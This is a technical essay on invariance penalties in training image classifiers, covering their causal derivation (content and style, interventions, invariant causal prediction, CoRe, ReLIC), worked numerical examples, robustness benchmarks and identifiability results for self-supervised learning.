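# Style invariance as a training penalty: its causal motivation and the evidence on robustness and clean accuracy

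## What the penalty is and what it is meant to achieve

An invariance penalty, also called consistency regularisation, is an extra term in the training objective of a machine-learning model. The term grows with the difference between the model's predictions for altered copies of one input, so training pushes the model to give the same answer when only irrelevant details change. Researchers used early versions in the 1990s for handwriting recognition. More recent work derives the penalty from causal models in which the alterations are interventions on "style", a factor that should not affect the answer. The aim is to make the model more reliable on unusual inputs without losing accuracy on ordinary ones.

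### Content, style and augmentation

*Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) divides the latent factors that shape an image, meaning those that nobody records, into content and style. Its example is a network that has to distinguish photographs of giraffes from photographs of dogs. The parts of the animal are content because they determine the answer. The background, lighting and camera lens are style, which changes the pixels but is assumed not to affect the answer.

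The network receives only pixels, with content and style mixed together, but an engineer can vary some of the style by making altered copies of each training image, for instance by rotating it, cropping it or turning it grey. This is called data augmentation. In plain augmentation, the network trains on the copies with the original label and only the ordinary task loss. Since nobody knows in advance exactly which factors are style, the choice of alterations in effect decides what counts as style, as Mitrovic and colleagues point out. For example, turning images grey doesn't change whether they show a giraffe, but it would ruin a training set for grading the ripeness of tomatoes, which is judged by colour.

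The causal argument needs a more exact language. A structural causal model gives each variable a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and, usually, some random noise. For the photographs the rules are

$$C := N_C, \qquad S := N_S, \qquad X := g(C,S), \qquad Y := h(C,N_Y),$$

where $C$ is content, $S$ is style, $X$ is the image, $Y$ is the label and the $N$ terms are independent noise. $S$ does not appear in the rule for $Y$. That omission is the whole assumption that style does not affect the answer.

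An intervention, written $do(S=s)$, replaces the rule for $S$ with the constant $s$ and leaves the other rules unchanged. This differs from observing that $S$ equals $s$. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a sprinkler. A farmer who finds the sprinkler running can infer something about the season, and so about rain, but she can't if she switched it on herself.

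The same gap can open up in a photograph collection. Suppose half the pictures show giraffes, and 90% of the giraffes but only 10% of the dogs stand on grassland. Then

$$P(\text{giraffe} \mid S=\text{grassland}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{giraffe} \mid do(S=\text{grassland})) = 0.5,$$

because moving every animal onto grassland would turn no dog into a giraffe. A network can do well on this collection by looking at the grass, and it will then fail on a dog in a field. Preventing that kind of error is the purpose of the penalty.

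Strictly speaking, the four rules above exclude such a collection because they generate $C$ and $S$ independently. Mitrovic and colleagues also assume this independence, which means that observing a style and setting it give the same distribution over content. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) instead lets content influence style and treats augmentation as a soft intervention, after which style may still depend on other variables.

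### Task loss plus disagreement

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, so comparing two predictions means comparing two distributions. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler),

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero on a class to which $p$ assigns positive probability. It is also asymmetric, so swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value.

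Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two altered copies of an input with label $y$. The general objective is

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell(f(x_1),y)+\ell(f(x_2),y)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the task loss, $D$ measures disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives plain augmentation.

A small example shows what the second term adds. The network sees two copies of a giraffe photograph and gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.6 on the other. The label loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it comes to 0.105 and 0.511, with a mean of 0.308. With only two classes, the KL divergence is

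$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.226$$

in one direction and 0.311 in the other. Now take a second network that gives both copies 0.735, which is the square root of $0.9\times 0.6$. Its mean label loss is again 0.308, and its penalty is zero. Plain augmentation scores the two networks alike. With $\lambda=1$ and the KL divergence averaged over both directions (0.269), the first network's objective is 0.577 and the second's is still 0.308.

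Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, argue that plain augmentation already encourages invariance indirectly, because the predictions on all copies of an input are trained to match the same label. If the network gave the correct label probability 1 on both copies, the predictions would already agree and the penalty would have no effect, so the explicit penalty matters when the fit is imperfect.

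The penalty also compares the probabilities of the wrong classes, which the label loss ignores. For example, with horse added as a third class, both copies could get 0.7 for giraffe, while one gets 0.29 for dog and 0.01 for horse and the other gets the reverse. Their label losses would be identical, but the KL divergence between their predictions would be 0.94.

A network can satisfy the penalty without learning anything. If it outputs 0.5 for every image, its penalty is zero and only its label loss of 0.693 counts against it. In the two-class example, this constant network has a lower total loss than the one that gives 0.9 and 0.6 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.43, but it never beats the network that gives 0.735 to both copies, whatever $\lambda$ is. A heavy penalty therefore does no harm by itself if the network can learn to be both accurate and invariant. It becomes a danger when the network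 can't do both and the easiest way to make its predictions agree is to ignore the image.

Several parts of the objective are open to choice.

The comparison can use the network's outputs or its internal features. Botev and colleagues prefer outputs because a user of the classifier cares about the distribution over labels. Features make more sense when the eventual task is unknown. However, the distance between features depends on their scale, so halving every feature cuts the squared distance to a quarter without making the network more invariant.

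The distance $D$ can be a KL divergence or a squared difference, and the two rank errors differently. The probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 have the same squared difference as 0.99 and 0.69, but the KL divergence from the first value to the second is 0.186 for the first pair and 0.323 for the second. Botev and colleagues also favour KL because it has the same unit as the label loss (nats, the unit of natural logarithms), which makes $\lambda=1$ a natural starting point. They average it over both directions to make it symmetric.

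Finally, the altered copy can be random or the worst one available. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, set out both. In the worst-case form the penalty is

$$R(f,x) = \sup_{x' \in G^x} D\big(f(x), f(x')\big),$$

where $G^x$ is the set of permitted versions of $x$, such as all its small rotations. The random form replaces the supremum with an average over $G^x$. A worst-case penalty targets the single alteration on which the network is least stable, but someone has to pay for the search at every training step.

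### From tangent propagation to stability training

The idea is older than its causal reading. In the early 1990s Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, wanted a digit recogniser whose output would not change when a digit shifted or rotated slightly. Let $s(\alpha,x)$ be the image $x$ rotated by the angle $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ varies, the rotated images trace a curve through the space of all images, and the derivative of $s$ at $\alpha=0$ is a tangent vector $t$ to that curve. Their penalty is

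$$\mu\,\|J(x)\,t\|^2,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. For a small angle the output changes by roughly $\alpha J(x)t$, so this is the squared-distance penalty in the limit of tiny alterations.

They already had an argument for preferring the penalty to training on distorted copies. Such copies closely resemble the originals, so each one adds little new information and learning is slow. The only real way to strengthen the effect of the copies is to enlarge the distortion, which soon changes the right answer, whereas the penalty's weight $\mu$ can be increased without enlarging the distortion. In a later chapter, *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition*, Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998) gave the standard warning against demanding too much invariance, which is that a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. They also acknowledged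 that few experiments with tangent propagation existed, and warned that a network without enough capacity would not benefit from so strong a constraint.

Virtual adversarial training searches for the direction to penalise instead of using a hand-picked one such as rotation. It looks for the small input change that shifts the network's prediction most, measured in KL divergence, and penalises that shift. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) relates this method to the tangent penalty.

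*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) applied the penalty to large image networks because these could give very different outputs for nearly identical images. For example, a classifier gave "fox" a score of 27% in one video frame and 63% in a neighbouring frame that looks the same to a person. Stability training adds random noise to the pixels of each training image and penalises the difference between the outputs for the clean and noisy versions.

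Stability training applies the task loss only to the clean image. Zheng and colleagues made this choice because ordinary training on the noisy copies made the network underfit. Their method therefore adds a penalty to plain augmentation and also drops the task loss on the noisy copies, which complicates any comparison between the two.

They call their penalty for classifiers a KL divergence, but the formula they give is a cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, so this version rewards confidence as well as stability. If the predictions for two copies agree at 0.735, the penalty is still 0.578.

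| Work | What it compares | Measure of difference | Choice of alteration | Inputs to the task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simard and colleagues | Output | Squared derivative | Fixed directions, infinitesimal | Original |
| Zheng and colleagues | Features or class probabilities | Euclidean distance or cross-entropy | Random pixel noise | Original |
| Yang and colleagues | Output | Squared distance or KL | Worst-case or random rotations and shifts | Original or worst-case copy |
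| Mitrovic and colleagues | Predictions on a task built from unlabelled data | KL | Random pairs of augmentations | Altered copies |
| Botev and colleagues | Class probabilities | KL, both directions | Random, several copies per image | Altered copies |

### Clean accuracy and four kinds of robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs a model classifies correctly when the inputs are unaltered and come from the same distribution as the training data. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the inputs have been altered. Robust accuracy means little unless the reader knows how the inputs were altered, and the literature uses at least four quite different tests.

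Natural corruptions are things like blur, snow, fog and sensor noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The score is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

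over corruptions $c$ that take no account of the network under test. Networks should not train on these corruptions beforehand. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure how far a network's error rises above its own clean error, because a network can improve on corrupted images simply by improving on all images. They found that much of the apparent progress between older and newer architectures was of this sort. A companion test counts how often the prediction flips between slightly different versions of an image. A constant predictor would get a perfect score on that one, so it cannot stand alone.

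Worst-case rotations and shifts are harder. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tests each picture at every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image. A network fails on a picture if it misclassifies any of the 775 versions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93% on clean images to 3% on this test.

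In the third test an attacker changes many pixels by tiny amounts to suit the particular network. Accuracy is then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $b$ is a small budget for its size. Most papers that speak of "adversarial robustness" without further comment mean this.

New domains are the loosest category, in which the test images show the same classes as the training images but come from a different source. Mitrovic and colleagues use ImageNet-R, which consists of different renditions of ImageNet classes. A drawing of a giraffe differs from a photograph in ways that no crop or rotation reproduces, so success requires invariance to styles that the training alterations never covered. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2022) includes a stricter version, in which all the training data come from a single domain.

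Success on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. Engstrom and colleagues found robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts to be "largely orthogonal". *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) reviews earlier work showing that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. Adversarial logit pairing, an invariance penalty on the squared difference between outputs for an image and its attacked copy, failed as a defence, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it made predictions considerably more stable under common perturbations.

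The empirical question is what the penalty adds to plain augmentation. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) tested stability training as an alternative to augmentation. The cleanest experiment compares training runs that use the same alterations, the same number of copies per image and equally careful tuning, and that differ only in $\lambda$. If the baseline had no augmentation, the measured effect of the penalty would include whatever the copies achieve on their own. The number of copies matters too, since Botev and colleagues found that using several per image raised accuracy even at $\lambda=0$. This comparison shows whether the penalty raises robust accuracy any further, on which of the four tests, and at what clean accuracy.

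## Deriving the penalty from a causal model

The causal argument for the penalty starts from a general property of direct causes. If a fixed mechanism produces $Y$ from its causes, changing those causes changes the mechanism's inputs but not the mechanism itself. Economists were calling this idea "autonomy" by the 1940s. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned it into a statistical method for finding causes.

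### Invariant causal prediction

The method needs data from several environments, for instance one set of plain observations and one set of experiments. Let $K$ be the set of direct causes of a target $Y$. In environment $e$,

$$Y^e = g(X^e_K, \varepsilon^e), \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_K,$$

where the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same in every environment. The predictors $X^e$ can have any distribution at all. It follows that the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes is the same everywhere, provided that nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself. Nobody has to know which of the other variables the interventions hit.

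Peters and colleagues use this property in reverse. For every set of variables, they test whether the distribution of $Y$ given that set is the same in all environments. They then report only the variables that all the passing sets share.

A small example shows why they take the intersection. Rainfall $R$ affects a harvest, $Y=R+\varepsilon$, and the harvest affects a farmer's income, $I=Y+\eta$. Both noise terms have variance 1. Rainfall has variance 1 in one region and 4 in another.

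- With no predictors, the test fails, because the harvest has variance 2 in one region and 5 in the other.
- Income alone fails too. The slope of harvest on income is 2/3 in one region and 5/6 in the other.
- Rainfall alone passes, with slope 1 and residual variance 1 in both regions.
- Rainfall and income together also pass, with slopes of 1/2 each and residual variance 1/2 in both regions.

Income is an effect of the harvest, but it still passes the test when grouped with rainfall, the true cause. Rainfall is the only variable in both passing sets.

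If each test has a 5% error rate, the reported set contains only direct causes with probability at least 95%. This is because the true set $K$ passes its own test with at least that probability, and whenever it passes, the intersection lies inside $K$. The reported set can still be small. With a single environment, even the empty set passes, so the method reports no causes. Extra environments can only increase the number of causes that the method can identify in principle.

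Invariance can only be tested or enforced where something varies, so an image training set with one fixed style gives no information about which features are style. A predictor can also pass an invariance test while still using a variable that isn't a cause.

### CoRe and groups of images

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, name two obstacles to using this idea on photographs. First, the predictors are usually effects of the target rather than its causes, because the animal causes the pixels. (They acknowledge that if the label is a person's verdict on an existing photograph, the image does cause the label.) Second, a causal model protects against arbitrary interventions on every predictor, which is more protection than a classifier needs. For example, it need not still predict "giraffe" after someone has painted the giraffe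 out of the photograph.

Their model therefore confines the interventions to style:

$$X^{\text{core}} := k_c(Y,\mathrm{ID}), \qquad X^{\text{style}} := k_s(Y,\mathrm{ID},N_S)+\Delta, \qquad X := k_x(X^{\text{core}},X^{\text{style}}).$$

$X^{\text{core}}$ is what Mitrovic and colleagues call content, $\mathrm{ID}$ identifies the particular object (say, the person in the picture), $N_S$ is noise and $\Delta$ is the external intervention. Style can depend on the class, so this model includes the collection in which most giraffes stand on grassland. The four rules excluded that collection because they made content and style independent.

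Nobody observes content or style directly. But two photographs of the same person with the same label have the same content under this model, so any difference between the predictions for them must come from style. CoRe, short for conditional variance regularisation, penalises that difference. Let $G_1,\dots,G_m$ be the groups of training images that share both label and identity, and let $\bar f_j$ be the mean prediction in group $j$. The penalty is

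$$\hat C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_{i\in G_j}\big(f(x_i)-\bar f_j\big)^2,$$

and training minimises the task loss plus $\lambda\hat C$. In classification $f$ is the logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. An image with no partner forms a group of one and contributes zero, so only a fraction of the images need identities.

For a group of two, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference. In the earlier two-class example, the copies with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 have logits of 2.20 and 0.41, so the penalty is 0.80. With data augmentation, the index of the original image serves as the identity, and CoRe becomes the squared-difference form of the general invariance penalty.

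The penalty has to use the variance conditional on the group. The total variance of the predictions is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them, and the network can't tell classes apart without the variance between groups. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights shrinks both.

Grouping also removes the need to name the style in advance. Photographs of one person may differ in lighting, pose and clothing, and the penalty acts on all of these. The grouping therefore determines what counts as style. The network can still use a feature that never varies within a group, such as a hat that someone wears in every picture, but it is penalised for using a relevant feature that does vary. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen accept that what counts as style can depend on the circumstances. They ask whether grey is an integral part of an elephant or whether an elephant of another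 colour would still count as one.

### Guarantees against large and small style shifts

CoRe comes with two theorems. The one for large shifts assumes that style enters the image linearly,

$$X = k_x(X^{\text{core}}) + W X^{\text{style}},$$

and that the classifier is a logistic regression with weights $\theta$ and score $x^{\top}\theta$. Let $L_\infty(\theta)$ be the worst expected loss as the permitted style shifts grow without limit. Ordinary training on the pooled images gives $L_\infty=\infty$ with probability 1. CoRe with an infinitely heavy penalty approaches the lowest achievable $L_\infty$ as the sample grows.

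An example with one style feature shows why. Suppose the classifier gives that feature a weight of 0.01, and an image of the positive class has a score of 2, for a loss of 0.127. Shifting the style by −1,000 lowers the score to −8 and raises the loss to 8.0, and larger shifts raise the loss without limit. Only a weight of exactly zero avoids this. Ordinary training almost never produces a weight of exactly zero, because in a finite sample the style is always slightly correlated with the label by chance. The infinite penalty, however, forces the scores within each group to be equal. If $x$ and $x'$ are in the same group, then $(x-x')^{\top}\theta=0$, and since the images in a group differ only in style, enough such pairs force the weight on every style direction to zero.

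If style has $q$ dimensions, "enough" means that the groups together contain at least $q$ images, not counting the first in each group, and that the differences between images in the same group span all $q$ directions. For example, if no two images in the same group differ in brightness, the penalty does not restrict the weight for brightness.

The pooled classifier trains on the same images as CoRe, including the grouped ones, so within this model the theorem's negative result also applies to plain augmentation. This is a theoretical difference between augmentation with and without the penalty, but infinite loss is a strict criterion. Under it, a style weight of 0.01 is as bad as a weight of 10. The loss is also infinite only if style can shift without limit, and the brightness of a real photograph can't.

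The theorem for small shifts bears more directly on practice, since it allows a finite $\lambda$ and general prediction functions. It measures a shift relative to the natural spread of style within groups. Let $\mathcal F_\xi$ be the set of distributions within a shift of size $\xi$ of the training distribution $F_0$. Then

$$\sup_{F\in\mathcal F_\xi}\mathbb E_F[\ell] \;\approx\; \mathbb E_{F_0}[\ell]+\sqrt{\xi}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell\mid Y,\mathrm{ID})}\Big].$$

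The left side is the worst loss under any permitted shift, and the right side is the training objective with $\lambda=\sqrt{\xi}$ and a penalty on the standard deviation of the loss within groups.

In the single-feature example, the style has standard deviation $\sigma$ within groups. If the loss changes with slope $b$ as the style changes, a shift of $t$ standard deviations in the harmful direction adds about $bt\sigma$ to the loss. The loss already has a standard deviation of $b\sigma$ within groups, so the increase is about $t$ times that standard deviation. Here $\xi=t^2$, so $\lambda=t$. Protecting against shifts of half a standard deviation therefore means setting $\lambda=0.5$.

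The approximation ignores higher-order terms, which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen warn could dominate under larger interventions. Their printed error term is also too coarse. It is of order $\max(\xi,\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ bounds the variance of style within groups, while the penalty term is of order $\sqrt{\xi\zeta}$, which never exceeds that maximum. A tighter expansion gives an error of order $\zeta(\xi+\sqrt{\xi})$, so the result still holds for moderate shifts when $\zeta$ is small. The result also assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, both the loss and the variance are noisy estimates.

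Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen acknowledge that the protection has a drawback, since a larger $\lambda$ lowers accuracy if future data resemble past data. One of their suggestions is to raise $\lambda$ until the loss on held-out data starts to increase considerably.

### ReLIC's causal graph

ReLIC (Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms), a method by Mitrovic and colleagues, learns a representation from images without using labels or object identities. A representation is the vector of features that a network computes from an input. This one has to be useful for later tasks $Y_t$ that nobody has specified yet.

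Their graph has three arrows, $C\to X\leftarrow S$ and $C\to Y_t$. The arrows it lacks encode the two assumptions from before, that style affects no task and that content and style are independent. From the graph they derive

$$p^{do(S=s)}(Y_t\mid C)=p^{do(S=s')}(Y_t\mid C)\quad\text{for all styles } s,s'.$$

The derivation is the same as in invariant causal prediction. The rule that produces $Y_t$ takes only content and noise as inputs, so the intervention $do(S=s)$ does not change it. An animal with a given set of parts is therefore equally likely to be a giraffe in any lighting.

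This step does not require $C$ and $S$ to be independent. If content influenced style, as *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* allows, the intervention would remove that influence and the equation would still hold. Mitrovic and colleagues use independence to justify treating changes of style as preserving content.

Since a network can't condition on $C$, which nobody observes, they put the representation $f(X)$ in its place and require

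$$p^{do(a)}(Y^R\mid f(X))=p^{do(a')}(Y^R\mid f(X))\quad\text{for all augmentations } a,a',$$

where $Y^R$ is a proxy task, meaning a task built from the unlabelled data.

Content satisfies this condition, but so do other representations. One that maps every image to the same vector satisfies it, because the distribution of answers given a constant is their overall distribution, which doesn't change with style. The raw pixels satisfy it too, because if an image determines its content, the probability of "giraffe" given the full image is the same whichever intervention produced the style. As in the farmer's income example, an invariant predictor may carry information it doesn't need. Other parts of the objective therefore have to exclude these alternatives.

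### Augmentations in place of interventions

Carrying out $do(S=s)$ on a photograph would mean retaking it in another style. Mitrovic and colleagues instead treat applying an augmentation $a$ as setting $S$ to a value $s_a$. They use random crops, horizontal flips, colour changes, greyscale, blur and solarisation, which inverts the bright pixels.

As they concede, the choice of augmentations defines style. This is a bigger problem for ReLIC than for a supervised classifier, because ReLIC has to assume that six alterations will not affect the answer on future tasks that are still unknown. Nobody can check that assumption until the tasks are known, and it is false if one of them is grading tomatoes by colour. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) therefore uses prior knowledge to find alterations that act only on variables the target does not influence.

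They also admit that a fixed set of augmentations cannot produce every style. In their example of telling dogs from giraffes, background is the first style they list, but none of the six augmentations puts a giraffe in front of a different background. A crop can remove some of the grassland and a colour change can turn it blue, but most of the giraffes still appear with the texture of grass, so the penalty does not train the network to ignore that texture.

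Cropping also has the opposite problem. ReLIC's crops cover anywhere from 8% to 100% of the image, so if the giraffe fills a quarter of the photograph, one crop may show its head and another only sky. The penalty then pushes the network to give both crops the same prediction. The network can't use features of the animal to do this, because the second crop doesn't contain the animal, but both crops share the light and the camera, which are style variables in the graph.

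### From the condition to a loss

ReLIC's proxy task is instance discrimination, in which every photograph is a class of its own and photograph $i$ has the label $i$. The network has to recognise an altered copy as coming from photograph $i$ and not from any other. In practice it compares each copy with the other photographs in the same training batch:

$$p^{do(a,a')}(Y^R=j\mid f(x_i))=\frac{\exp\!\big(\phi(f(x_i^{a}),h(x_j^{a'}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\!\big(\phi(f(x_i^{a}),h(x_m^{a'}))/\tau\big)}.$$

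Here $x_i^{a}$ is photograph $i$ after augmentation $a$, $\phi$ is a learned similarity score, and $h$ is either the same network as $f$ or a slowly updated copy of it. The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the best match. Each comparison involves two altered images, so a pair of augmentations counts as one style intervention.

The full objective is

$$-\sum_i\sum_{(a,a')}\log p^{do(a,a')}(Y^R=i\mid f(x_i))\;+\;\alpha\sum_i\sum_{(a,a'),(b,b')}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{do(a,a')}\,\|\,p^{do(b,b')}\big).$$

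The first term is the contrastive loss, which pulls copies of one photograph together and pushes different photographs apart. It prevents the collapse to a constant representation. The second term is the invariance penalty, where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$.

Suppose a batch contains three photographs, two of giraffes and one of a dog. Under one pair of augmentations, the first giraffe photograph's scores (already divided by $\tau$) are 3 with itself, 2 with the other giraffe and 0 with the dog. Under another pair they are 3, 0 and 2. The network matches the photograph to itself with probability 0.705 in both cases, so the contrastive loss is 0.349 each time. But the second-highest score has moved from the other giraffe to the dog, and the KL term is 0.449. The penalty trains the network to keep the photograph's similarities to the others stable across augmentations, which is plausibly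 useful if a later task sorts animals by species.

This penalty is also stricter than the invariance condition it implements. The condition concerns the distribution of the answer given a value of the representation, and a representation made of raw pixels satisfies it. The penalty compares the network's outputs for altered copies of the same photograph. This is closer to counterfactual invariance, which means that a prediction would stay the same if only the style changed. Most of the penalty's effect on a network comes from this stricter requirement, which the causal graph alone doesn't imply.

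Instance discrimination also fits the graph poorly because the proxy label should depend on content alone, but here the label is the photograph's index, which depends on everything in the photograph. Suppose the batch contains two pictures of the same dog, taken seconds before and after someone switches on a lamp. Their content is identical, but their labels differ. A network that ignores lighting can at best give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. To do better on the proxy task, it has to keep information about the lamp. Lowering the contrastive loss then conflicts with lowering the invariance penalty, unless the colour changes are strong enough to hide the difference in lighting.

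### Refinements and the transfer to later tasks

Mitrovic and colleagues use refinement to explain why telling photographs apart should help with telling cats from dogs. A classification task divides a dataset into parts, one for each answer. A second task refines the first if each of its parts lies wholly inside one part of the first. Sorting by breed refines sorting into cats and dogs because no breed contains both. Instance discrimination puts each photograph in a part by itself, so it refines every task on the dataset.

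Their Theorem 1 states that if $f(X)$ is an invariant representation for a refinement $Y^R$ under style interventions, it is also an invariant representation for every task $Y_t$ that $Y^R$ refines. For cats and breeds the proof is a sum:

$$p^{do(s)}(\text{cat}\mid f(X))=\sum_{r} p(\text{cat}\mid \text{breed } r)\;p^{do(s)}(\text{breed } r\mid f(X)).$$

The first factor is 1 for a cat breed and 0 for a dog breed, whatever the lighting. The second factor is assumed not to change with style, so the total can't change either. If an image gets 0.5 for Siamese, 0.3 for Persian, 0.15 for poodle and 0.05 for beagle in both daylight and lamplight, it gets 0.8 for cat in both.

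Invariance on a finer task implies invariance on a coarser one, but the converse does not hold. For example, lamplight could swap the probabilities of Siamese and Persian while the probability of a cat stays at 0.8. A finer proxy task therefore imposes more invariance than the later task needs, and instance discrimination imposes the most. Mitrovic and colleagues expect coarser refinements to need less data.

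They also cite the theorem for the claim that minimising the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee generalisation. The theorem cannot establish this because it gives only a sufficient condition for invariance on later tasks. A network trained with $\alpha=0$ might still meet that condition, or generalise without meeting it.

The theorem also does not show that training with $\alpha>0$ achieves the invariance it assumes. It assumes that predictions are exactly equal under every style intervention, whereas training makes their average disagreement small under six kinds of alteration. The difference between exact equality and small disagreement is easy to handle, because merging classes can never increase a KL divergence. If the predictions for two copies have a KL divergence of 0.05 over breeds, their divergence over species is at most 0.05. This does not address the difference between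 the six alterations and all possible styles.

Mitrovic and colleagues use the word "generalises" for the theorem's conclusion, which has two further limits. A constant representation satisfies both the premise and the conclusion, so the theorem guarantees stability but not accuracy. They also define refinements on a given dataset, where a photograph's index determines whether it shows a cat. A new photograph has no index, so the definition doesn't cover it.

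A separate argument in their appendix partly addresses accuracy. It replaces the KL term with a limit on the squared distance between the features of an image and those of its altered copies. If a crop of one stingray photograph closely resembles a crop of another, keeping each photograph's features close to those of its own crops also brings the two photographs' features closer together. Under further assumptions, including a smooth network and enough overlap of this kind, the features of each class become more concentrated, and a published bound on classification error for contrastive learning then applies. The amount of overlap depends on the images and the augmentations, and Mitrovic and colleagues note that with too little overlap, there may be no distance limit that concentrates the features.

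### What the graph leaves to the designer

The causal model yields the condition that the answer should have the same distribution under every intervention on style. It also makes explicit the assumption behind the penalty. Simard and colleagues, who had no causal model, expressed that assumption only as a warning about particular digits.

Almost everything else in ReLIC's objective is a design choice. Mitrovic and colleagues state that any distance between distributions could replace the KL divergence. One argument for KL, which they don't make, is that it cannot increase when breeds are grouped into species, while a squared difference can. If the probabilities for two copies differ by 0.1 on each of four breeds, up on both cats and down on both dogs, the squared differences add up to 0.04 over breeds and 0.08 over species. But this argument comes from the use of a refined proxy task, and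 other divergences share the property.

The weight $\alpha$ has no causal meaning either. The graph implies equality, but a finite $\alpha$ only penalizes departures from it. In CoRe, by contrast, the theorem for small shifts ties both the form of the penalty and its weight to the size of the shift. In their experiments, however, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen mostly use the variance of the logits instead of the standard deviation of the loss that the theorem requires.

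The softmax over the batch is furthest from the causal model. In the graph, $p(Y^R\mid f(X))$ is a fixed distribution, but in training its possible outcomes are the images in the batch. If a batch has one giraffe and the rest are dogs, the giraffe is easy to recognise, so both predictions are close to 1 and the KL term is near zero even if the features have moved a good deal. In a batch full of giraffes, the same movement could produce a much larger KL term. The strength of the penalty on an image therefore depends on the batch size, the temperature and which other images are in the batch, as well as on $\alpha$.

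## When an augmentation can stand in for an intervention

ReLIC treats a crop or a colour change as if it were an intervention on a photograph's style. Later theory gives conditions under which a network trained to produce matching outputs for altered copies of a photograph keeps the content and drops the style. These conditions depend on whether the training uses labels.

### Recovering content without labels

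*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, lets content influence style, which ReLIC's graph rules out. Its model is

$$c := f_c(u_c), \qquad s := f_s(c,u_s), \qquad x := f(c,s),$$

where the $u$ terms are independent noise.

In this model, an altered copy is a counterfactual that shows how the same photograph would have looked if its style had arisen differently. To compute it, we keep the photograph's noise terms, replace the rule for $s$ with a randomised rule, and render the image again as $\tilde x = f(c,\tilde s)$. This is a soft intervention because the new style may still depend on the content and on the old style. Only some of the style variables need to change, so a flip can leave the colours unchanged.

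Von Kügelgen and colleagues define content as whatever the copies always share. A network $g$ "block-identifies" the content if its output is $h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. This output contains all the information about content, and nothing about style except what the content implies. It doesn't have to separate the content variables. If the content were neck length and leg length, $g$ could output their sum and difference instead.

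The version of their theorem closest to practice concerns a smooth network with $n_c$ outputs between 0 and 1, where $n_c$ is the number of content variables. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2 - H(g(x)).$$

The first term is an invariance penalty on the representation. The second rewards entropy, which prevents the representation from collapsing to a constant. Contrastive losses approximate this objective as the number of comparison images grows. By the theorem, any exact minimiser of the objective block-identifies the content.

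1. Some function of the content alone has a uniform distribution over the permitted outputs. It gives both copies the same output, so its penalty is zero, and no other distribution on that range has higher entropy. Every minimiser must therefore also have zero penalty and uniform outputs.
2. Suppose a minimiser's output changed with some style variable at some point. Because the network is smooth, the output would change throughout a small region around that point. Augmentation moves the variable within that region with positive probability, so some pairs would get different outputs, which contradicts step 1.
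3. The output therefore depends on content alone. By an earlier result, a smooth function that turns the $n_c$ content variables into $n_c$ uniform outputs must be invertible.

Each assumption can fail in a recognisable way.

| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Copies share all the content | One crop shows the giraffe and the other only sky |
| Every style variable sometimes changes | No alteration replaces the background, so the network keeps the grass |
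| Style variables can vary separately | Brightness and contrast always rise by the same amount, so the network can keep the difference between them |
| The image determines content and style | A tree hides the neck, and the animal could be a giraffe or an antelope |
| The original process could have produced the altered image | Colour distortion produces combinations that no lamp would |
| The network has $n_c$ outputs | Spare outputs fill with style, because that raises the entropy |
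| The latent factors are continuous | Species is a discrete category |

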